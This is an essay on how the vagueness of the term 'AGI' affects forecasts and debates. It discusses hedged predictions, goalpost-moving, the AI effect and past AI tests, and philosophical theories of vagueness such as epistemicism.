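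Jensen Huang went back and forth in this way in 2026. He said in March that AGI had arrived, said in August that it had arrived for certain tasks, and dropped the qualification again in September. This doesn't prove that he planned it, but a defender could answer critics of the September statement by pointing to the August one. Boudry and Braeckman, in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, write that a skilled pseudoscientist may exploit such switches to accuse critics of misrepresenting him.

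In a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel warned against calling every such case a fallacy. A motte and bailey is a body of doctrine, and some of the people who profess it may make the bold claim while others defend the modest one. It is fair to criticise them together if they share the doctrine. Two forecasters who have only the word "AGI" in common do not share a doctrine, so neither has to answer for what the other means by it.

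Companies can benefit from leaving "AGI" loosely defined. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that broad promises survive disappointment better than narrow ones because the people who make them can change direction or choose a new name, while makers of a narrowly defined product such as insulin find it harder to recover from failure. The argument is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's promoters, so it explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Microsoft now describes its aim as "humanist superintelligence", which is meant to go far beyond human performance but for clearly defined purposes. Changing an aim in this way is an evasion only if the company then claims to have kept its old promise.

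### Tetlock's evidence

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring forecasts, found that many public forecasts can't be scored, often because their words for probability are too vague. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that when people are asked what "could" or "might" means, they give anything from about 10 to about 85 per cent. As an example, he cited the columnist Thomas Friedman's warning in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastward could set off a nationalist backlash in Russia. He said pundits who write like this have learned to appear to make risky predictions without doing so.

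Vague probability words protect a speaker more than a vaguely defined event does. If the best system at the deadline is on rung 0, "AGI will arrive by then" is false on every admissible reading, but "AGI could arrive by then" is not refuted. Vague probability words can also do harm when nobody is trying to be evasive. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good.

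In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how much information is lost when forecasters use phrases like "likely" or "moderate confidence" instead of numbers. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them to the few coarse levels that such phrases allow. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, which answers the common complaint that exact percentages are false precision in a subject as messy as politics. The study doesn't show that people can forecast vague events, because the organisers had worded every question precisely enough for a judge to record the outcome.

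Tetlock's best-known study had the same safeguard, so it shows how experts perform when they can't shift the meaning of a term. It ran for almost 20 years, and he published it in 2005. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each expert rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. According to a review of the later book *Superforecasting*, the study collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. About 15 per cent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 per cent of the events they considered certain did not.

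Many experts who had been wrong defended their forecasts in other ways. Some said that the event had nearly happened, or that it was still coming and only the date was off. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that many also remembered their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been, which is a good reason to write forecasts down. Tetlock then compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far they should have, given the odds they had set beforehand. According to Collins, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59 per cent of the required distance, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, moved 19 per cent. If the evidence called for a drop from 80 to 40 per cent, a typical fox would drop to about 56 per cent and a typical hedgehog to about 72. Precise questions therefore let others see a forecaster's mistakes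 even when the forecaster doesn't admit them.

### Are vague claims untestable?

It is tempting to conclude that a forecast about AGI can't be tested at all. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. "AGI" has no agreed boundary.
2. If a word has no agreed boundary, then whatever happens, a forecaster who used it can find an admissible reading on which the forecast came true.
3. If a forecaster can always do that, no outcome can refute the forecast.
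4. Therefore no outcome can refute "AGI by 2030".

The first premise is true, and the third mostly spells out what refutation means, but the second is false. If the best system at the end of 2030 is on rung 300, it falls short on the loose, middle and strict readings, so the forecast has failed. The enthusiast could announce that 300 tasks were enough, but he would be using the word in a way that others need not accept. The same applies to the sceptic if the best system is on rung 970. The limits of acceptable use are blurred too, so people might disagree about rung 490, but that doesn't save the forecast if the best system is on rung 300.

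*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that bold claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker specifies the tasks, how they are scored and the resources the system may use, partly because a small change in the mix of tasks can change the verdict. On the ladder, this can happen only near a threshold. Replacing 20 of the 1,000 tasks moves a system by at most 20 rungs, so on the middle reading the verdict can change only for systems on rungs 780 to 819. The paper also proves that no algorithm can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. People can still find out that a particular system fails, just as they can watch a particular program stop even though no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

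When a forecast uses a vague term, borderline outcomes can't refute it, because people can dispute whether the term applies to them. The more likely a borderline outcome is, the less testable the forecast is. This fits Popper's view that testability comes in degrees. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a similar point by comparing reaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The area's boundary is blurred, but that matters only to someone near it. A driver in Chicago knows that he isn't there yet and that he should head west, whatever he thinks about the outlying towns.

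The comparison is less reassuring in 2026 than it would have been in 2016, when every system was far from AGI on almost any definition. Greg Brockman expects roughly the present generation of models to cross most people's threshold, and if he is right, current systems are already in the range where definitions disagree. The vagueness also matters more when progress is slow. The loose and strict thresholds are 450 rungs apart, so for a system that climbs 450 rungs a year, the choice between them shifts the date of AGI by only 12 months. At 100 rungs a year, it shifts the date by four and a half years, which is longer than the time left until the end of 2030.

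The ladder also understates the problem, because it assumes that everyone counts the same tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas's sense of AGI was satisfied by 2023, while no test may ever satisfy people who require consciousness. If a forecaster may choose among these meanings afterwards, almost every plausible outcome lies in the disputed middle, and the argument from vagueness comes close to being right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers the objection that AGI is not a coherent threshold, since systems are strong in some areas and weak in others. It replies that "performs all tasks at expert level" is coherent however uneven the systems are. That definition is clear, but it is so strict that a sceptic could deny AGI for years by pointing to one remaining failure. The report also suggests, more usefully, that forecasters should state exactly what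 they are predicting and follow several abilities separately. Even a forecaster who only says "I mean the share of paid work, and I mean well over half" has given up most ways of avoiding refutation, without having drawn a sharp line.

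## Goalpost-moving and the AI effect

Goalpost-moving means changing the criterion for a claim after seeing evidence that would have settled it under the old one. It differs from vagueness, which lets a forecaster who never defined his terms choose a reading after the event. Goalpost-moving can happen with any kind of claim. A government that promised to halve hospital waiting times, for example, might start measuring them from a later appointment. The AI effect is the narrower tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

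Goalpost-moving and the AI effect often go together. A critic who said in 1990 that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be intelligent, and in 1997 that chess is only calculation, has done both. But someone who grew up with route-finding software and has always thought of it as a mere tool has not moved the goalposts, because he never set any, even if his grandparents would have called the program intelligent. And a company that defines AGI as 800 tasks on the ladder, then lowers the threshold to 500 when its best system reaches 700, has moved the goalposts in the opposite direction from the AI effect.

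### Tesler's theorem

The best-known statement of the AI effect is usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". The computer scientist Larry Tesler came up with it in about 1970, and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In his online *CV*, Tesler says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The misquotation is about which research counts as AI, and the original is about which abilities count as intelligence. In her history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in what counts as AI research, in which other fields absorb the programs that work and AI researchers keep only the problems they haven't solved. This happened to software that reads printed text. A field can lose its successes this way even if nobody denies that they required intelligence.

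Tesler was describing a habit he saw in other people. He thought it came from wanting intelligence to be uniquely human, and he noted that they treat clever animals the same way. Anyone who used his theorem to define intelligence could never be wrong in saying that machines lack it. Their threshold for AGI would always be one rung above the best system on the task ladder.

### Chess and Go

In the same book, Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction. He recalled, with a warning about hindsight, that it had seemed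 far-fetched to him even in 1979.

Hofstadter had claimed that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence. Deep Blue disproved this by playing at that level without general intelligence, so he was right to conclude that chess is a poor test, and doing so was not goalpost-moving. The charge better fits a critic who had said that winning at chess by any method would be intelligence, and who then complained that Deep Blue won by brute-force search. Hofstadter also took the subject seriously. A 1997 Stanford University announcement, *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, lists chess and Go among the fields he chose for public discussions of whether computers were approaching human creativity.

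In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo began beating the world's best Go players. Erik Santoro, then a doctoral student in psychology at Stanford, noticed that people who discussed these victories often sounded defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do. According to Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, Santoro's colleague Benoît Monin heard people dismiss each advance as only mimicry and pattern matching. Monin responds that people also learn by imitation. These impressions would be stronger evidence of goalpost-moving if Santoro and Monin had a record of what the same people said about Go before AlphaGo's victories.

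Davis and the other researchers behind a later test, the Winograd schemas, wrote that nobody had thought chess or Go essential to building an intelligent agent, since most people play them badly and are no less intelligent for it. This fits Davis's own recollection but not Hofstadter's book. AI's critics never agreed on a single set of goalposts, so it is unfair to accuse one critic of abandoning a standard that only another had set.

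### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test, built from Winograd schemas, that he hoped would be easy to mark and hard to cheat. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. A program would get one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule of thumb that ignored the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, would work only half the time. Levesque and his colleagues believed that a program would need common sense to do better, and they estimated that people would score close to 100 per cent.

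At the only formal Winograd Schema Challenge contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent and the rest did no better than chance. In May 2019 a program reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense.

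Kocijan and colleagues had evidence for their claim that programs beat the Winograd Schema Challenge without common sense. When other researchers corrected for lax marking, for clues left in the sentences and for overlap with the models' training text, the models' scores dropped significantly. The claim might still look like goalpost-moving, especially as two of the colleagues, Davis and Gary Marcus, are well-known critics of claims made for AI. The evidence from a harder successor, WinoGrande, is less clear. Its makers collected about 44,000 sentences and filtered out many that gave the answer away, yet a program soon scored 91.2 per cent. Kocijan and colleagues treat this as another test beaten without common sense, and point out that simple word association still solves many of the filtered sentences. A defender of the programs could reply that they had passed a test designed to prevent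 such shortcuts.

Some people had doubted the test before any program came close to passing it. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and would not lead to understanding. The following year the researcher Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success on the schemas alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. The designers had considered asking programs to explain their answers, but dropped the idea because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

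### The Turing test

Turing's imitation game was an even better-known test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it in its classic form. An interrogator exchanged text messages with two "witnesses" at once, one a person and one a machine, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. The 284 participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. The researchers instructed some of the language models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

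| Machine | Persona? | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Guessing would produce a rate of 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than that among both students and workers, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. ELIZA's low rate shows that they weren't simply guessing.

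Whether the result is evidence of intelligence depends on what interrogators were looking for. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of the most reliable signs of a real person was that the witness didn't know something. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems. They suggest that Turing may have seen intelligence as the biggest obstacle to seeming human, but that other differences have become more noticeable as machines have grown more like us. They don't accept that the models won by tricks alone, since to win each game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person.

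Many people were unimpressed by the result, and some had good reason to be. Critics had objected since the 1960s that human judges are too easily fooled, and by the 1980s philosophers had argued that no single test could be decisive. People who already held those views in 2010 did not shift their standards by dismissing the result in 2025, but those who had called the test the gold standard, or who now ask for expert judges or an hour of conversation, should explain why their standards changed. Stricter versions are reasonable, since Turing suggested five minutes and left the choice of judges open, but it matters whether people ask for them before or after a machine passes.

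### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Some critics had already written down what they would accept as AGI. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus recalls that he and Davis proposed several concrete tests of AGI in 2023 as part of a bet he offered Elon Musk. The hardest was to convert arbitrary proofs written in ordinary language into symbols that a computer can verify. The others included following the plot and motives in a film and cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

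GPT-6 Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof does not meet a standard that requires formalising "arbitrary" proofs, though success on a random sample of published proofs could. Someone who holds to the whole list can also admire the mathematics and deny that AGI has arrived, because a proof is no evidence that a system can work in a kitchen. The year's results are more awkward for a critic who had said that original mathematics would be the decisive sign. Such a critic could repeat the old reply to Deep Blue, that the machine searched and did not understand. That reply was easy to believe about a program that could only play chess, but it needs more support when the same kind of model also writes software and holds a conversation.

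### Loosening the criterion

Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to preserve it, whereas the leading laboratories now try to remove it. Marcus complains of the same reversal. He argues that economic definitions of AGI drop the "general", because a company could in principle replace every job with a separate narrow program. He calls a definition based on profits absurd because it would make the iPhone an AGI. He also accuses Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of fitting the term to whatever systems existed in 2023.

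At least one item on Marcus's list is not a case of loosening. OpenAI's economic definition appears in its 2018 charter, five years before the company's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which Marcus treats as the earlier and stricter standard. The problem is ambiguity, because OpenAI had two definitions in use and could choose between them.

Marcus says his own goalposts have not moved. Since May 2023 he has defined AGI as any flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least "comparable" to a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, approved the wording. But "comparable" is vague, so his threshold could shift a lot without any change in the wording. He commits himself to much more with his film and kitchen tests.

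A dispute about Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, shows how a definition can be applied more loosely while its wording stays the same. The policy analyst Dean Ball said that the model was basically AGI, or at least met the charter's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in early 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, giving the example that Opus 4.5 could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. This is a good objection under the definition she quotes from Wikipedia, which covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", but a weak one under the charter's, which requires only most valuable work. A system could fail at running vending machines and still meet that standard.

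Her broader point is more relevant to the charter's words "most" and "highly autonomous". She thought AI agents still learned poorly on the job and lacked flexible long-term memory, and so failed more often at long, open-ended projects. Settling the matter would require a count of paid work, which neither of them had. Cotra thought the argument wasn't worth much effort because the term "practically begs to be watered down".

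People can also protect a claim by pushing back its date. "AGI is coming" cannot be proved wrong if the speaker never says when. But a forecaster can keep pushing back a date without being evasive. Suppose he thinks that in any year that begins without AGI, there is a 10 per cent chance of its arrival. The date by which he thinks it more likely than not is then always six to seven years away, so each year without AGI pushes it back by a year, even though his estimate of the yearly chance has not changed. Those years should still count as evidence against his estimate. If it were right, the chance of twenty such years in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so after twenty years he should start to doubt it.

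People can also switch terms. Once many had said that AGI was here or nearly here, the term no longer suggested something distant and momentous, and some speakers turned to "superintelligence" or "powerful AI". The switch is harmless if they first say how the old claim turned out. A forecaster who predicted that AGI would transform the economy by 2026, and who now predicts that superintelligence will do it by 2032, still needs to say how the first prediction turned out.

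Cotra first answered that AGI had not arrived, then proposed a new milestone to replace it. The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, with the chips, robots and power plants they depend on, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks it could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The new term is vague too, because she expects a period when a few people still do odd jobs in the supply chain and nobody knows whether they are replaceable. But the cases that clearly meet it are very far from those that clearly don't. She also expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast absurd, so the new term brings out real disagreement better than "AGI" does.

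### Why criteria drift

Some experiments suggest that standards can shift even when nobody is defending an earlier claim. Santoro and Monin listed ten human traits that AI seems to share, such as using logic and recognising faces, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humour, morality and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Then about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings. Simmons reports another experiment in which merely telling people that AI was improving had the same result.

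Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect", but it differs from what Tesler described. If Tesler was right, people should have rated logic as less essential to being human once machines were good at it. The researchers expected that too, but ratings of the traits humans share with machines did not change. They also asked what makes us human, and someone could come to think love more essential to humanity without changing their view of whether any program is intelligent. The participants took part before ChatGPT was widely known, and some later evidence points the other way. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, people rated real people as less human when machines showed social and emotional skills, though the effect was smaller if the machines also had abilities no human could have.

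A simpler mechanism, which doesn't depend on threatened pride, is that people broaden a concept as examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some of the 21 students in the analysis, dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 per cent of the total to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call some in-between dots "blue" that they had earlier rejected. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Telling people that blue dots would become rarer, asking them to be consistent, or offering $10 to the five most consistent did not prevent the shift.

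The closer parallel to the AI effect is a reversed version of the experiment, in which blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent and the 22 students began to reject dots they had earlier called blue. In the same way, people who see impressive machines every week may come to reserve "intelligent" for even more impressive ones, without remembering that their standard changed.

None of this shows how AI researchers judge a new system. Levari and colleagues tested students on quick judgements, while a researcher may have months to think and a written definition to consult. Expertise also doesn't guarantee a fixed standard. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals judged whether images showed a type of abnormal blood cell. The share of images that did fell from 50 to 20 per cent. When participants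 got feedback after each answer, both groups became less willing to identify a cell as abnormal as such cells became rare, though the professionals changed less. That is the opposite of what happened with the dots, and matches what Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe as the usual finding when people search for rare targets. Without feedback, neither group's standard changed significantly.

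The professionals in the blood-cell study could be checked against answers agreed by specialists, but nobody can tell a researcher after each verdict whether a system really was AGI. In their review of earlier work, Lyu and colleagues find that the drift seen with the dots occurs most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know beforehand how common the target is and have no clear standard. Disputes about AGI are closer to those conditions than routine laboratory work is, so experts' judgments of AGI may well drift too, but nobody has tested this yet.

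### When a change is legitimate

Refusing ever to change a criterion would be a mistake, because it would oblige us to call Deep Blue a general intelligence if we had once said that chess required one. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos faced a similar problem with scientific theories, which scientists constantly adjust to deal with awkward results. He held that an adjustment is progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure. His criterion and three others make a workable test for a changed standard:

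- Did the person announce the change before the result?
- Does the new criterion serve the purpose of the old one better?
- Would the person apply it to a rival's claim as well?
- Does it lead to new predictions?

The date of the announcement is the easiest of these to check, but it isn't enough by itself, since people often discover that a test is bad only when something passes it. The Winograd designers withdrew their test after programs beat it. Their purpose, to detect common sense, stayed the same, and they were as hard on their own test as on its successor. Others could also check their explanation, since a program that relies on leftover clues should do worse when researchers remove them. Programs' quick success on WinoGrande counts somewhat against the designers, but on the whole their revision was legitimate. Hofstadter, who had objected in 2011, had nothing to revise.

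Jensen Huang's statement that AGI had arrived "for certain tasks" uses the term poorly. The qualification defeats the purpose of the word "general", and the statement predicts nothing that people did not already know. Huang would probably apply the same standard to rivals, but he sells chips to most AI companies, so he has little to lose by doing so. Applying a looser standard evenly is weak evidence in its favor when the speaker benefits whoever meets it.

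A critic who says that an AI proof is only search can be judged in the same way. He should be willing to say the same of a mathematician who found a proof by trying thousands of approaches. He should also be able to name something that a searcher without understanding could not do, such as adapting the proof to a related problem or explaining which step is the key one. If he names something and the next system does it, his objection has been fairly refuted. If he can't name anything, he is using Tesler's theorem as a definition, so that intelligence means whatever machines haven't done yet.

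People may still disagree about the original purpose. Someone who adopted the charter's definition to predict unemployment will accept a collection of narrow programs as AGI, but someone who wanted to know whether machines can think will not. Much of this trouble could be avoided by asking people early on, as Boutilier asked the Winograd designers, whether a system passing the test would be enough to convince them. Anyone who says no should state, before the test begins, what else they would need to see.

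## Epistemicism and unknowable boundaries

Epistemicism is the view that every vague term has a sharp boundary and that we cannot know where it is. On this view, a borderline case has an answer that we cannot know. A man with thinning hair either is bald or is not, but we cannot find out which by counting his hairs. Timothy Williamson, whose book *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence of the view, holds that if someone takes a heap of sand apart one grain at a time, there is a particular grain whose removal means it is no longer a heap. The other leading epistemicist is Roy Sorensen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness.

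Suppose the boundary of "AGI" on the task ladder lies between rungs 731 and 732. Then exactly one of the thousand steps in the sorites argument, the one from 731 to 732, is false, and that is enough to block the absurd conclusion. An epistemicist claims to know that there is a boundary, but not where it is.

### The argument from logic

Williamson's main argument is that denying the boundary leads to contradiction. Suppose someone says that "M is AGI" is neither true nor false for a system M on one of the middle rungs.

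1. Truth principle: "M is AGI" is true if and only if M is AGI.
2. Falsity principle: "M is AGI" is false if and only if M is not AGI.
3. Supposition: "M is AGI" is neither true nor false.
4. Since the statement is not true, M is not AGI (from 1).
5. Since the statement is not false, it is not the case that M is not AGI (from 2).
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition is wrong.

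The same reasoning applies to every rung, so each rung either is AGI or is not. Since rung 0 is not AGI and rung 1,000 is, there must be a first rung that is AGI, and the rung just below it is not.

The truth principle is hard to give up, because calling a statement true seems to add nothing to making it. But *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1994) describes how people who believe in a third status between truth and falsity can resist the argument. If "M is AGI" has the third status, then the claim that it is true is false. The two sides of the principle then differ in status, and the principle holds only in the weak sense that whenever one side is true, so is the other. This weak principle does not let us infer that M is not AGI from "the statement is not true", so line 4 fails.

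Wright would rather reject the supposition in line 3. He thinks that our use of the word leaves the question open in a borderline case, so one competent speaker may call M AGI and another may deny it. Anyone who says that the statement is neither true nor false implies that both speakers are mistaken. Endicott's *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997) similarly holds that the argument shows at most that we must not deny that a vague statement is true or false, which does not oblige us to assert that it is one or the other. Williamson replies that this neutral attitude breaks down where it is unclear whether a case is borderline at all. Endicott answers that Williamson has misdescribed those cases.

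If neutrality is an option, epistemicists need a further reason to believe in the boundary, and Williamson gives one. He considers classical logic "vastly superior to the alternatives in simplicity, power, past success", and thinks it sensible to accept hidden boundaries to keep it. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, rejects the view but concedes that most of its rivals have hidden boundaries too. If some rungs are neither truly AGI nor truly not AGI, there is still a lowest rung that is truly AGI. If truth comes in degrees, there is a lowest rung at which "this is AGI" is completely true. Nobody knows where those rungs are either, so dropping classical logic does not remove the hidden boundaries that people find incredible.

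Sorensen has a separate argument about two clones who grow from short to tall at the same speed, and it carries over to AI systems. Suppose a laboratory trains two identical systems, A and B, and A starts slightly earlier and stays one task ahead. If two processes are alike and equally fast, the one that starts first should finish first. A therefore finishes becoming AGI before B does, so at some moment A is AGI and B is not, although they are only one task apart. Wright replies that this rule holds for processes with a precise end, such as water evaporating from a bowl, but not for those with a vague end, such as becoming tall. An epistemicist will reject this reply because he thinks "is tall" is also precise, so the argument is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

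### Why nobody could find the boundary

Epistemicists also have to explain why we can't find the boundary. Williamson starts from the idea that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. A person knows something only if the same belief, formed in the same way, could not easily have been false. From this he derives the margin-for-error principle: we can know that a term applies to a case only if it also applies to very similar cases.

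Wright illustrates the principle with a row of garden canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Someone who judges them by eye cannot know which is the last cane under six feet, because her eye is not accurate to a sixteenth of an inch, and if she picked the right one it would be by luck.

Suppose again that the boundary on the ladder lies between rungs 731 and 732, and that the margin is 30 rungs, an invented figure. A person can know that a rung is AGI only if the rung 30 below it is also AGI, so she can know this only from rung 762 upwards. She can know that a rung is not AGI only if the rung 30 above it is also not AGI, so she can know this only up to rung 701. The 60 rungs from 702 to 761 are the borderline cases. To locate the boundary, she would have to know that rung 731 is not AGI and that rung 732 is, but both are borderline. Even a margin of one rung would prevent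 this, because she could know that rung 732 is AGI only if rung 731 were AGI too.

With the canes, she could use a tape measure. Suppose she has the equivalent for AI, a complete set of test results showing that M does exactly 740 tasks. She is no longer uncertain about M's abilities, but on Williamson's account she still cannot know that M is AGI, because the boundary could easily have been somewhere else. Its position depends on how people use the word, and small changes in use would move it. Yli-Vakkuri (2016), discussing this part of the theory, calls such words "semantically plastic", a term from John Hawthorne. If a few more newspapers had used "AGI" a little more strictly, the boundary might have been at 745. She would have accepted the sentence "M is AGI" on the same evidence, but it would have been false, and further tests of M can't remove that kind of luck.

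Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, points out that the explanation also fits the fact that borderline zones have blurred edges. Knowing that one knows something requires a further margin. With a margin of 30 rungs, a person can know that a rung is AGI from rung 762 upwards, but she can know that she knows this only from rung 792 upwards. She therefore can't tell exactly where her knowledge begins.

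Some philosophers accept sharp boundaries but reject Williamson's account of why we cannot know them. For most of *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) assume that sharp boundaries exist, and they argue that Williamson's safety principle does not explain our ignorance of them. Wright objects that Williamson explains only why our present methods fail. Judging the length of canes by eye also fails, but that doesn't make their lengths unknowable. To show that no better method could exist for "AGI", Williamson has to show that nobody could work out the boundary from the facts about how the term is used.

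Another objection is that our attitude to the supposed boundary does not look like ignorance. Robert Williams, in a survey of theories of vagueness, contrasts it with his attitude to a lottery. He cannot know in advance which ticket will win, but he is comfortable with the thought that one will, and few people feel that way about there being a last non-heap. Nicholas Smith denies that we can even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair. Epistemicists reply that anyone who bet against each of the thousand steps on the ladder being the boundary would have to lose once, because systems must become AGI at some step. They conclude that a sensible person gives each step some small probability, however odd that feels. But a critic who thinks there is no such step will not agree that any of the bets is lost.

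Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* explains our hesitation without appealing to hidden facts. Someone who can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full may hesitate when a person who can't see it asks whether it is "pretty full", because "yes" would suggest a fuller glass and "no" an emptier one. He would hesitate just as much if he knew the level to the millilitre. An engineer who knows that her system is on rung 740 could decline to say whether it is AGI for the same reason.

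### Has AGI already arrived?

If epistemicists are right, "AGI has arrived" is already true or false, provided that the speaker uses "AGI" in a single sense. Jensen Huang was therefore either right or wrong when he said it in March 2026. Some system has been or will be the first AGI, but if it is a borderline case, nobody will ever know which system it was.

Like the gap between the loose and strict readings, this ignorance matters less if progress is fast. With the boundary at 732 and a margin of 30, a laboratory whose best system goes from rung 650 to rung 800 in one release can know that this release brought AGI, without knowing whether 740 tasks would have been enough. If each release adds ten rungs, about six releases in a row will fall in the zone where nobody can know whether the system is AGI.

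### Whether use could fix a boundary

The hardest part of epistemicism to believe is that the way people talk could set such an exact boundary. Jackman (2004), in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, imagines two heads with 342 hairs each, averaging 5.0001 millimetres long on one and 5.0002 on the other. Nothing anyone has said about baldness seems to separate the two heads, but under epistemicism the boundary between bald and not bald could fall between them.

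Williamson answers that how people use a word does fix its boundary, but in a way too complex to trace. On his view, a word's meaning can't differ unless people's use of it or their surroundings differ. He has no method for calculating the boundary from use, and sees no reason why one must exist, since his rivals can't calculate meanings from use either. Sorensen adds that critics overrate the role of decisions, because words acquire much of their meaning passively.

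The answer doesn't show that vague words have sharp boundaries. If meaning depends on use, two communities that talk in exactly the same way will mean the same by "bald", but the meaning they share could just as well be blurred. Wright objects that epistemicists cannot say even roughly what would make "tall" begin at one exact height, and he calls their position "a kind of semantic mysticism". The usual examples of words with hidden boundaries don't help them. People who say "water" intend to refer to whatever that stuff really is and leave the details to chemists, but nobody who says "stand roughly here" intends there to be an exact line for someone to discover.

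"AGI" would be more like "water" if there were a natural break in AI capability, a level above which systems could suddenly learn anything. Researchers could then find the boundary by experiment, but Greg Brockman's remarks about Astra suggest that no such break has appeared.

The difficulty is worse for a recently coined word, because there has been so little usage to fix its boundaries. Jackman supposes that someone casually invents "bink" for a shade of pink common on houses in Bermuda. An epistemicist seems forced to say that the inventor gave the word exact limits without noticing. The group that adopted "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 was likewise naming an ambition, and nobody chose the level of capability at which the term would begin to apply.

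Soames (2010), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, describes a closely similar case. Islanders invent the word "bluege" by pointing at things, declaring every blue shade on the island to be bluege and every green shade not to be. No object on the island has a shade halfway between. If one later washes ashore, even someone who knew every relevant fact would have no better reason to call it bluege than to deny it. Soames concludes that the word is undefined for that shade. Similarly, in 2002 people could point to chess programs, which were clearly not AGI, and imagine a machine that clearly was, but they had no systems in between to argue about.

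Williamson considers an invented word, "dommal", defined as applying to all dogs and to nothing that is not a mammal. The definition doesn't cover cats. Williamson concludes that cats are not dommals, because nothing in the definition makes the word apply to them. Wright compares this with a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones and to reject anyone without a doctorate, and then adjourns. It would be absurd to infer that Dr Smith will not get an interview. If a term failed to apply wherever our use of it left the matter unsettled, no borderline system would count as AGI, and sceptics who deny that AGI has arrived would win those cases without an argument.

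People also use "AGI" in conflicting ways. An epistemicist can say that all this use together fixes one public meaning, or that the term has several senses, each with its own hidden boundary. If it has several, the epistemicist must say whose use counts towards which sense, but the groups of speakers overlap. Brockman, for example, belongs to the AI industry, to a company with its own charter, and to the general public.

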